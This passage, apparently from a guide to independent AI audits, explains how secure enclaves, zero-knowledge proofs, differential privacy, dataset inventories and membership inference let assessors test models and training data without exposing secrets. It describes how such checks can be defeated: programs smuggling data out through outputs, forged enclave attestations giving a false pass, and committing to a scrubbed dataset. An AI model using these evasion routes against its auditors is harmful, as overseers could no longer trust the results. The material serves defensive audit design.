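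The developer also takes a risk, because it has to read the program closely enough to catch one that smuggles data out. A program could return 8,297,114 as a "count" when the digits encode part of a document.

This simple form of remote execution does not keep the poison requests secret, because the developer can read whatever the assessor sends to its server.

### One run inside a secure enclave

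A secure enclave protects both sides' secrets. It is a sealed part of a processor, and its operator cannot read the code or data inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues designed and built a way to run AI tests in an enclave (*Attestable Audits*, 2025).

1. The enclave starts up, and the hardware computes a hash of the software it has loaded. Engineers call this hash a measurement. The software is public, so anyone can rebuild it and work out what the measurement should be.
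2. The enclave generates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the secret key, which never leaves the enclave, can decrypt it.
3. The hardware signs an attestation, a statement that contains the measurement and the public key. It signs with a key that only the hardware maker's genuine products hold.
4. The developer and the assessor each check the signature and compare the measurement with the value they expect. If either finds a mismatch, it sends nothing.
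5. The developer encrypts its model and sends it in, along with the decryption key, which it has locked with the enclave's public key. The assessor does the same with its test.
6. The enclave decrypts both, computes their hashes and runs the test.
7. It releases one overall result, with a second attestation that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the test questions. Both go into a public log.

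The insurer can use the log to confirm that a particular test produced a particular score on a particular file, without seeing the test or the file.

The prototype ran a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights in an enclave on an ordinary processor, at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments). The same model on a graphics chip, the usual hardware for AI, cost $0.12, or about 48 times less. (The paper's text gives a ratio of 21.7, which matches its price for an ordinary processor without an enclave.) The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and the slow processor accounts for the rest. If each poison request and its answer came to 300 tokens, the whole test would take six days and cost about $58, a trivial part of an assessment costing $300,000.

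The size of the model is a bigger obstacle than the price. The researchers compressed the model to four bits per weight so that it would fit in the enclave's memory. The compressed copy scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the graphics chip. An enclave can do the compression itself and sign a statement that the compressed file came from the original, but this doesn't show that the two behave alike. For a claim as strict as 1 in 1,000, the assessor should test the version on sale.

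Graphics chips with built-in enclaves reduce both problems. Schnabl and colleagues expected them to cut the extra cost to as little as 5 times. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5% for the chips themselves in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*.

The poison test also needs three toxicologists to read the answers, which they can't do inside an enclave. The two sides could release the answers to the panel, or they could run an AI grader in the enclave and measure how often it disagrees with the toxicologists.

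### From stand-ins to a real model

Trask and colleagues report a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and UK AISI used GPT-2 (an old, small model) and five rows of a biology dataset as public stand-ins for secrets. Each organization reviewed and approved the test program without seeing the other's files. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the files and computing took 1 minute and 11 seconds. Most of the time went to agreeing on what to run, which would presumably take much longer with real secrets.

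The first test of a company's real model came in 2026. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, a group that makes AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own prompts. Neither assessor saw the weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the model's responses. In March, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to research such methods with OpenMined, as announced in NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

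The enclaves in the Gemini tests ran on Google's own cloud, so the company that owned the model also operated the machines. This matters because several discoveries in 2026 showed that enclaves don't always keep their operators out.

### Hardware weaknesses found in 2026

In September, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with brief physical access to a server could undermine Intel's and AMD's enclaves with a device made from $159 of parts, and could also forge an attestation on Intel's. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack that can read the memory of AMD's enclaves and forge their attestations. The attacker needs control of the server, which the operator has. AMD planned to send server makers fixes for a related attack in November and for Mior in December, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts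 Steal Secrets* (2026). The 2024 trial had relied on the same AMD technology.

Another weakness is that an assessor could check the attestation of a sound enclave and then unknowingly send its secret test to a compromised machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research into this kind of attack led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection to the enclave, and none stopped the attack. Systems already in use were vulnerable, including one that Meta runs for WhatsApp.

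An operator that can read the memory can steal the test or the weights. Forging an attestation is worse for the insurer, because the operator can then run the test on a different model and publish a pass that looks genuine.

These attacks take skill and, in some cases, a visit to the data center, so an enclave is still much better than a promise. But the assessor should insist that a company other than the developer operate the machines and that the servers have the latest fixes. It should also avoid sending a test that would be dangerous if leaked, such as detailed questions about biological weapons.

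Schnabl and colleagues point out that if the test runs on hardware from two makers, a false result would have to get past both makers' enclaves, but a flaw in either enclave could expose the secrets.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The developer can run the computation on any machine and produce a proof that it was done correctly. The proof reveals nothing else about the secret inputs.

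Suppose a toy model has two secret weights, *u* and *v*. To score an input of two numbers, it multiplies the first by *u* and the second by *v*, then adds the results. The developer says the input (3, 5) scores 31.

Before anyone chooses a test, the developer publishes a commitment to its model's weights, *c* = *H*(*r*, *u*, *v*), where *H* is a hash function, *r* is a secret random number, and *u* and *v* are the weights. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) describes a proof that also covers the hash calculation, so the developer cannot commit to one model and run another.

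**Writing the circuit.** The developer and assessor write the computation as an arithmetic circuit, a list of simple operations such as additions and multiplications. Here the circuit has to confirm two equations:

3*u* + 5*v* − 31 = 0

*H*(*r*, *u*, *v*) − *c* = 0

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) gives the general form as *C*(*x*, *w*) = 0, where *x* is everything public (3, 5, 31 and *c* in the toy example) and *w* is everything secret (*u*, *v* and *r*). A real model's circuit has billions of operations. The circuit also works in whole numbers, so the developer usually has to round the weights, which can slightly change the answers.

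**Proving.** The developer's software records the result of every operation. In many proof systems, it then encodes the results as polynomials, chosen so that two of them are identical only if every operation is correct. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at most at *d* points, so the software has to show that they agree at a point it cannot choose. A hash function picks this point effectively at random. If *d* is a billion and there are 2²⁵⁵ possible points, a false claim has less than a 1 in 10⁶⁷ chance of passing. The software also mixes random numbers into the polynomials so that the revealed values don't give away the weights.

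**Verifying.** The assessor checks the proof using only the public numbers. This usually takes far less time than repeating the computation.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows, using zero-knowledge proofs, that models with private weights had reached stated scores on public test questions. Schnabl and colleagues describe generating such proofs as orders of magnitude slower than their own enclave-based method, so enclaves are more practical for large models.

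Keeping the test questions secret is harder, because whoever produces the proof needs both the weights and the questions. The assessor can work around this by revealing the test only after the developer has committed to its weights. The developer can't retrain the committed model, but it now knows the questions, so the assessor needs a new set for the next release.

### A perfect proof about the wrong dataset

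A proof shows that a computation was correct for certain inputs, but not that they were the right inputs. Suppose the developer trains its model on data that contain 5,000 hospital files, then removes those files from a copy of the data and commits to the copy. It can prove that the screening tool flags nothing in the committed data, and the proof will be valid even though the model learned from the hospital files.

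An enclave would sign the same misleading result. To rule this trick out, the developer would have to prove that training used the committed data, which a system called ZkAudit is designed to do. The developer could also serve customers with different weights from the ones tested. Proving that each answer came from the committed weights would rule that out.

The program needs checking too. If the screening tool misses one medical record in 20, the data could still contain medical records even if a proof correctly shows that the tool flagged nothing. The assessor should therefore test the tool on known records before anyone pays for a proof.

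### How answers leak secrets

A model's answers can reveal the model even if every file stays hidden. The toy model's first score showed that 3*u* + 5*v* = 31. If the assessor then learns that the input (1, 1) scores 7, it knows that *u* + *v* = 7 and can solve the two equations to get *u* = 2 and *v* = 5, which is the whole model. Copying a large model takes far more queries, but Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that people could still extract one this way.

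Training data can leak in the same way. An assessor asks how many documents mention a diabetes diagnosis, and the answer is 412. It then asks for the same count, excluding documents that name Maria Keller, and the answer is 411. Each question looks harmless, but the two answers together reveal that exactly one document both names Keller and mentions a diabetes diagnosis.

Limiting the number of questions limits how much information can leak. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, so 100 answers reveal at most 100 bits. The compressed eight-billion-weight model holds about 32 billion bits, so the limit protects it well. The limit protects Keller much less, because the one fact that matters to her takes only one bit. Twenty answers are enough to identify one document among a million.

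### Differential privacy

Differential privacy protects individual records by adding random noise to each answer. Formally, a method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible answers *S*,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*)

This means that adding or removing one record can change the chance of any answer by a factor of at most *e*^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

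The standard method for a count draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero, and sets its scale to 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, the noise is within about 6 of zero 95% of the time. The two answers about diabetes might then come out as 409 and 414, and someone who saw both could infer almost nothing about Keller from the difference.

The noise also limits what anyone can infer. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that Keller's document was in the data could be at most 62% sure after one answer. But the ε values of successive answers add up, so after ten answers the total is 5 and the limit rises to 99.3%, which is hardly any protection. To keep the total at 1 over ten questions, the developer has to set ε at 0.1 for each, and the noise then ranges up to about 30 in either direction. The guarantee covers one document at a time, so it is weaker for a person who appears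 in twenty documents.

Someone has to choose ε and track its total. The British government's profile of PySyft, *OpenMined*, describes manual and automated ways to do this. The manual way is for organizations new to such tools.

Noise of this size doesn't matter for some claims. If the claim is that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of a billion documents lack a license, the limit is a million documents, and an error of 30 is negligible. But the claim that the data contain no medical records depends on the difference between zero and one, which differential privacy hides. The insurer's assessor would need an exact count, and if the count isn't zero, somebody has to read the documents.

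## Inspecting a proprietary training dataset

California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, so an assessor can learn a little about a dataset before getting access to it. The summaries are short, and neither law requires an outsider to confirm them before publication. They are still worth reading first, because the assessor can then report any source that appears in the developer's private records but not in the public summary.

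### What the law makes public

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to post documentation about their training data on their websites (*Civil Code section 3111*). It covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and offered to Californians, whether free or paid. The law firm Goodwin (2026) counts 12 categories of required information. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026), these include where the data came from, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information.

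The answer about personal information is too coarse for the insurer, because "yes" would be true of both a dataset with a few email addresses and one with 5,000 hospital files.

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to overturn the law in December 2025. It argued that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The judge saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but xAI had to show that it was likely to. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge found its arguments too general and hypothetical.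 xAI has appealed, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the six-page template as a "common minimal baseline". Providers must report separately on public datasets, private datasets, pages collected from the web, user data and synthetic data (material that another model generated). The Commission can already enforce this requirement for newer models, but providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

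For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched in January 2026 for AI providers' public summaries of training content. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller providers and a similar document from Microsoft, and graded all five against 242 criteria. The Swiss Apertus models came first, with 93% for transparency. Microsoft's document on its Phi-4 model got 33%. Where the summary template asks about public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows the laws on personal information.

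The graders read the documents but didn't compare them with the data. This matters when a developer says its data are licensed, because it then has relatively little to disclose under the template. Bria AI reported training only on licensed data and earned an A for usefulness, but that grade doesn't show that the licenses exist.

### From the inventory to the filtering logs

The assessor needs the developer's files, and first asks for an inventory of every source, with the date and method of collection, the number of documents, their total size and any license. The inventory should include sources that the developer collected and later dropped.

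The developer then commits to the dataset, so that it can't remove anything after learning what the assessor plans to examine. A hash tree lets the assessor check individual documents without processing every file, which checking a single hash of the whole dataset would require. The developer hashes each document together with a secret random number, hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing until one hash is left, which it publishes. To prove that a document belongs to a dataset of a billion, the developer reveals the document, its random number and 30 other hashes, one for each round of pairing. The assessor can recompute the published hash from these. The assessor should choose its random sample only after the developer has published the hash.

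Next, the assessor checks whether the numbers add up. Suppose the insurer's developer supplies these figures.

| Stage | Documents |
|---|---|
| Web pages collected | 3,200 million |
| Removed as duplicates | 1,900 million |
| Removed as low quality | 380 million |
| Removed by the medical-records filter | 20 million |
| Web pages left | 900 million |
| Licensed documents added | 100 million |
| Expected total | 1,000 million |
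| Documents actually in the training files | 1,004 million |

The dataset contains four million more documents than the inventory accounts for. An engineer may have loaded one source twice, or somebody may have left a purchased collection off the list. Four million is only 0.4% of the dataset, but that is enough to include a large hospital's archive. The assessor should compare sizes as well as counts, because 10,000 patient files joined into one long document would add only one to the count.

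The assessor then traces a random sample of documents to their origins. For a web page, it finds the address in the collection log and compares the text with an archived copy. For a licensed document, it finds the contract and checks that the license covers AI training and was in force when training began. It must also check whether the licensor had the right to license the document. A forum may be able to license its members' posts, but it can't license a newspaper article that a member pasted into one.

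A random sample of 3,000 documents will probably miss a small source. A source that supplies 50,000 of a billion documents would contribute 0.15 documents to the sample on average. The assessor should therefore also draw a few hundred documents from each source in the inventory.

The verifier then searches for forbidden content and finally examines the filtering code and logs. It can rerun the code on some of the raw pages and compare the result with what the developer kept. It can also plant a few hundred known medical records among those pages and count how many the filter removes. The verifier uses the logs to check whether the filter ran on everything. If the raw pages were in 32,000 files and the medical filter's log lists only 31,900, the filter did not run on the other 100 files, which held about 10 million pages.

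### Why random samples miss rare material

The search for forbidden content can't rely on sampling. Suppose 3,000 images in a dataset of 5 billion are illegal, and an assessor examines one million images at random. The illegal share is 0.6 per million, so the sample contains 0.6 illegal images on average. The chance that it contains none is

(1 − 0.0000006)^1,000,000 ≈ *e*^−0.6 ≈ 0.55

The assessor therefore has only about a 45% chance of finding at least one. If it finds none, it can conclude only that the dataset holds fewer than about 15,000, with 95% confidence.

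A reviewer would have to inspect about five million images to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 3,000. At ten seconds per image, this would take one person about seven working years, and they would find about three.

Finding the rest requires searching the entire dataset, which a computer can do if a list of what to look for already exists. Child-protection organizations keep hashes of known abuse images for this purpose. An ordinary hash matches only identical files. A perceptual hash, such as the one in Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses an image, so it can also match altered copies.

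### The search of LAION-5B

In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory inspected LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion links to captioned web images. Developers had used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

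Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that the first attempt checked a sample an outsider had flagged as suspicious and found no matches. Microsoft's PhotoDNA service accepted about five queries a second by default, and checking the whole dataset at that rate would have taken about 37 years, so Thiel had to look where the images were most likely to be.

1. LAION, the nonprofit that built the dataset, had scored each image for how likely it was to be unsafe. Thiel sent the links with the highest scores to PhotoDNA, which fetched the images itself, so Stanford never downloaded them.
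2. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view such images, checked the matches and removed false ones.
3. Thiel then searched for images with content similar to the confirmed ones, using numerical descriptions of the images. In one segment of the data, 27 matches led to 2,773 further candidates, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*.
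4. A classifier from the child-safety organization Thorn looked for abuse images that were not on any list. The Canadian center checked its top results too.
5. Thiel also compared hashes stored in the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023) reported that the search produced 3,226 suspected images and that outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them. A random sample of a million links would have had only about a 16% chance of including any of the confirmed images. The true number is probably higher, because about 30% of the links Thiel checked no longer worked. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that there were two to five times as many.

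LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023. LAION (2024) released a cleaned version the following August, after comparing the dataset with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian center and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, plus a list from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links. Cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on it. The week of the release, Runway ML withdrew an older version of Stable Diffusion that could still produce abuse images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

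LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes the larger estimates, but the bound covers only images on the lists, and LAION used exact hashes, which miss altered copies. LAION's own figures suggest that the lists had large gaps. The two child-protection organizations' lists matched at most 1,147 links between them, so if LAION counted each link once, at least 1,089 matched only Thiel's list, though some of those may be suspected images that nobody confirmed. Thiel's larger estimate was a guess, so the real total remains unknown.

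LAION had run its own filters before publishing the dataset. Thiel's criticism of them is a good argument for having a specialist read the filtering code. Some of the keywords were legal terms such as "underaged", which people who post child sexual abuse images don't use in captions. Thiel thought LAION could have removed every known image while assembling the dataset if a child-safety organization had helped.

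Thiel's study needed the links, LAION's safety scores and the stored hashes, all of which were public. Nobody outside the developer could have done it on a closed dataset, where outsiders depend on what the owner reports. Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (January 2026) reported that Amazon had flagged hundreds of thousands of items in 2025, and that child-safety officials complained it had not told them where the material came from.

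In April, Amazon (2026) told Senator Charles Grassley that its scans had flagged 1,098,047 items, all of which it removed before training. Human reviewers found that 4,376 were real and the other 99.6% were false alarms. Outsiders could not have corrected the original count and cannot tell how many images the scans missed.

The insurer's assessor has a harder search because nobody keeps a list of the world's medical records, so it has to run its screening tool on every document. It can still use Thiel's third step and search for records similar to each confirmed one, which may find kinds of record that the tool misses.

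### Searching OpenAI's data for news articles

A court can force a developer to let outside parties inspect a proprietary dataset. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models without permission, and the Daily News brought a similar case. In the fall of 2024, OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers two virtual machines for searching its training data. The lawyers and their experts spent more than 150 hours on the search in November, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit*. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that the court allowed inspection of ChatGPT's source code only in a secure room with no internet connection.

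Then OpenAI's engineers erased the search data on one of the machines. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI recovered most of the files but not their names or folder structure, and that the newspapers told the court they could not tell without these where their articles had been used in the models. A match shows that the files contained a copy of an article, while the file's name and location can show which dataset it belonged to, and so which models may have been trained on it.

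*OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* (Yadav, 2024) reports that the newspapers had to redo weeks of work after the deletion, which they called accidental. OpenAI's lawyers denied that the company had deleted any evidence and blamed a change to the machine's settings that the newspapers had requested.

Whoever was right, the newspapers had left their only usable copy of the results on a computer their opponent controlled. An assessor should agree with the developer in advance that it can save its search results elsewhere every evening. Results too sensitive to leave the building can go onto a locked drive that the developer's engineers can't alter. Both sides should also approve any change to the machines in writing.

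Since then, much of the dispute over evidence has concerned ChatGPT's outputs rather than its training data. A federal panel combined a dozen similar cases in April 2025. The next month, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs (Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI then had to give the publishers 20 million conversations with users' identities removed. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs that predate a filter meant to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. She postponed a decision on penalties against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

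OpenAI told the court in October that its expert had found 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one in 830,000. The figure is evidence of how often ChatGPT repeats articles to users, but it is very weak evidence of how many articles are in the training data, because a model can learn from millions of articles and rarely repeat one. The filter may also have blocked copies in chats that took place after OpenAI installed it.

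The publishers argue that OpenAI designed the text-extraction programs used in preparing the data to strip out copyright notices and similar information, according to a summary of their brief in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). Only an inspection of the code could settle the accusation, and the court has not ruled on it.

*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers now claim infringement of 10.8 million works. According to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026), the main question before Judge Sidney Stein is whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, which US law permits without a license. Even a perfect inspection of the data could not answer that question. On November 6, Stein accepted 56 outside briefs on the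 case. The full October briefs from both sides are under seal, so almost three years after the lawsuit began, the public still can't see much of the evidence.

### When half the data are missing

An assessor can inspect a dataset correctly and still reach a false conclusion if the developer hands over only part of it. Facebook mistakenly gave incomplete data to academics who were studying how people share links and misinformation. It had told them that the data covered all its American users. In September 2021, it apologized because about half of those users were missing, The New York Times reported. Facebook had left out users whose political leanings it could not infer from their activity.

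Checking the files alone would not have revealed the problem. A hash would have matched, because nobody had altered the files after Facebook prepared them. The counts would have agreed with any inventory made from the same files, and every record would have traced to a real user. A larger sample would not have helped, since the missing users could not have been in it. Their absence also skewed the results, because people who show little interest in politics probably share different links from people who show a lot.

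Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, found the error by comparing the data with a report on widely viewed posts that Facebook had published separately. METR applied the same principle at OpenAI when it drew messages from a shared board and looked for the transcripts they came from. An inspector could check training data against invoices from data sellers, the collection program's log, or old backups.

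The comparison can use a small sample. If half the dataset is missing at random, the chance that ten items drawn from the second record all turn up is 1 in 1,024. If 299 items are drawn and all turn up, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that less than 1% of what the second record covers is missing. The comparison has to allow for documents that the filters properly removed, so the inventory should include dropped sources and the logs should list what each filter removed.

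Comparing two records can't reveal a source that is missing from both. For example, an engineer who copied hospital files from a personal drive might leave no invoice or collection log entry. A dishonest developer could also remove the same items from both records if it knew which ones the assessor would compare. The assessor should therefore choose the second record only after the developer has committed to the dataset and, where possible, get that record from someone else, such as the companies that sold the data. Even if the dataset is complete, the assessor needs a separate check to establish that the developer trained the model on it.

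## Testing from outside what a model was trained on

When a developer won't open its data and no court orders it to, an assessor can still look for traces of the data in the model. None of the methods requires the dataset, but most require the probability the model gives to each word. The basic task, called membership inference, is to determine whether the developer trained a given model on a given text. Texts in the training data are called members, and all others are called non-members.

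Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tested classifiers trained through Google's and Amazon's commercial services and showed that black-box access could be enough to reveal which records a classifier had trained on. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where membership alone reveals that someone was in the hospital. Language models have turned out to be much harder to test.

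### A text the model predicts too well

Training raises the probability that a model gives to its examples, so the simplest test measures how well the model predicts the text. The usual measure is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to each token (word fragment). For a text *x* of *n* tokens,

*L*(*x*) = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁)

A loss of 3.0 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 20. The test flags *x* as a member if *L*(*x*) is below a threshold.

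However, some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them. A discharge letter full of stock phrases will have a low loss in any good model. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, describe several corrections. One divides the loss by the size of the text after compression, because repetitive text compresses well. Another looks only at the least likely tokens, ignoring the stock phrases. A third subtracts the loss of a reference model, a second model that has not trained on the text:

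*L*(*x*; target) − *L*(*x*; reference)

If the target predicts the letter much better than a comparable reference model does, the letter's stock phrases are probably not the reason.

The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, takes this further. As *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes it, the tester trains dozens of reference models, some with the text and some without, and fits a bell curve to the losses of each group. The test statistic compares how well the two curves explain the target's loss:

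Λ(*x*) = *p*(*L*(*x*) | trained with *x*) / *p*(*L*(*x*) | trained without *x*)

Suppose the reference models trained with a letter have an average loss of 2.90 on it, those trained without it average 3.00, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the target's loss is 2.88, Λ is *e*^2.8, or about 16. The observed loss is about 16 times as likely if the developer trained on the letter as if it didn't.

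### Why the early successes were doubtful

To measure how well a test works, researchers need texts they know are members and texts they know are not. Several early studies separated the two by date. The WikiMIA benchmark, for example, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. Tests scored well on it, but they may have been detecting the age of the articles.

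Two checks support that suspicion. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a classifier that only counted the words in each article, without access to any model. It identified 94.7% of the WikiMIA members with a false positive rate of 5%, far better than the best published test. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) replaced the older articles with others that the model had never trained on. A popular test still separated them from the newer articles, with an AUROC of about 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing. Since neither group contained members, the test could only have been detecting some other difference.

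Duan and colleagues ran five tests on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion weights and were trained on a public dataset, the Pile. They drew members and non-members from the same sources and period. No test had an AUROC above 0.6 except on computer code. When they instead used Wikipedia articles from August 2023 onward as non-members, the best AUROC on the largest model rose from 0.58 to 0.80.

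They give two reasons for the poor results. First, developers usually train a language model on each text only about once, among billions of others, so one text leaves little trace. Second, texts in the training data share wording with texts outside it. For example, 41% of the seven-word sequences in medical articles that the models had not trained on appeared somewhere in the training data.

This overlap also makes it unclear what a finding of membership means. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag non-members that closely resemble a member, and warned that a developer could use this to discredit an assessor in court. Duan and colleagues found the opposite error when they replaced one token of a training text with a random one. The simple loss test no longer flagged the text, though it kept nearly all of its information.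 An assessor could make both mistakes with hospital letters written on a shared template.

Wang and colleagues found a cleaner way to choose the texts. They took members from the texts used in training just before a checkpoint, and non-members from those used just after it. Developers shuffle training data, so the two sets are of the same kind. None of the six tests the researchers ran this way on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights had an AUROC significantly better than chance.

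### What the strongest tests achieve

The weak results could mean the tests were too simple, because few researchers can afford to train reference models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models, each with 10 million to 1 billion weights, and ran LiRA with 128 reference models for each target. LiRA beat guessing, but under normal training conditions its AUROC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.55.

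Training repeatedly on the same data made detection easier. For a model with 140 million weights, the AUROC rose from 0.57 after one pass through the data to 0.80 after ten. In another experiment on a model of that size, 713 of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as the most likely members were members, so an assessor who accused the developer of using all 1,000 would have been wrong about 287. Random picks would have included about 500 members, since half of all the candidates were members.

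The best evidence from 2026 comes from repeating part of a real model's training. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2, a model with 1 billion weights whose data and training recipe the Allen Institute for AI has published. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's original training with the chosen documents added. They compared the result with the institute's released model, which was trained on the same data in the same order except where the new documents went in.

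For documents that appeared once, comparing the new model with its twin gave an AUROC of 0.77, but at a false positive rate of 1% it caught only 3.8% of members. A refined score caught 8.8%, and setting a separate threshold for each source raised this to 31%. No outsider would have a twin this close, and without any reference model, the tests stayed within 0.07 of chance. For arXiv papers that appeared several times, the test began to catch most members between four and eight copies.

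Even with the twin, a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. The new model was also better at predicting arXiv papers that had not been inserted, probably because it had trained on similar papers. That improvement was nearly twice the extra benefit of inserting a paper. A model might therefore be unusually good at predicting a university's papers because it trained on similar papers by other people.

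These tests remain weak on larger models. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights, and the best had an average AUROC of 0.68. Scores rose with model size up to 13 billion weights and then leveled off. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other material, so a good result on them would overstate how well a test works on medical letters.

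### From a flag to a probability

As with the screening tool for medical records, most of a test's flags can be wrong when few of the candidates are members. Take a test that flags 5% of members and 1% of non-members, and let π be the share of candidate texts that are members. The probability that a flagged text is a member is

0.05π / (0.05π + 0.01(1 − π))

Suppose an assessor tests 10,000 letters, half of which were in the model's training data (members). The test flags 250 members and 50 non-members, so a flagged letter has an 83% chance of being a member. If only one letter in a hundred is a member, the same test flags 5 members and 99 non-members, and that chance falls below 5%.

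Published evaluations usually make half the candidates members of the training set, which makes attacks look more reliable. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's flags became much less reliable with more realistic shares of members and models trained to avoid memorizing. Its ranking of the texts was still useful, so an assessor who later gets access to the developer's files could search first for the letters with the highest scores.

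### The false positive rate that nobody can measure

That calculation uses a false positive rate of 1%. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that outsiders cannot find out the actual rate for a large commercial model. When an author accuses a developer of using a particular text, the relevant rate is the probability that the test would flag that text if the developer had trained the model without it. Measuring this means retraining the model without the text, preferably many times. Outsiders don't have the data or the training recipe, and could not afford the computing power.

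Testing other texts that the model has not seen does not measure the false positive rate for a particular text. Suppose a poem resembles several popular songs, so half of all models trained without it would still predict it very well, while they would predict other unseen poems badly. A test calibrated on the other poems would appear to have no false positives, but its false positive rate for this poem would be 50%.

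The argument seems right for closed models. It is weaker for a model like OLMo 2, because an outsider can train a close copy from the published data and recipe, though they could search the data directly instead. A developer could lend an assessor its recipe and computing power, but a developer willing to do that could show the assessor the data.

Other methods avoid estimating how the model would have behaved if it hadn't been trained on the text, or make that estimate easier to defend. These methods need either some preparation or an unusual kind of text.

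| Method | Access | What must exist first | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted random string | Word probabilities | A string that the owner drew at random and published before the developer collected its data | The developer trained on text containing the string |
| Question-order test | Word probabilities | A published test whose questions are in arbitrary order | The training data included the test in that order |
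| Dataset inference | Word probabilities | Private texts of exactly the same kind, which the developer cannot have used | The developer trained on much of the collection |
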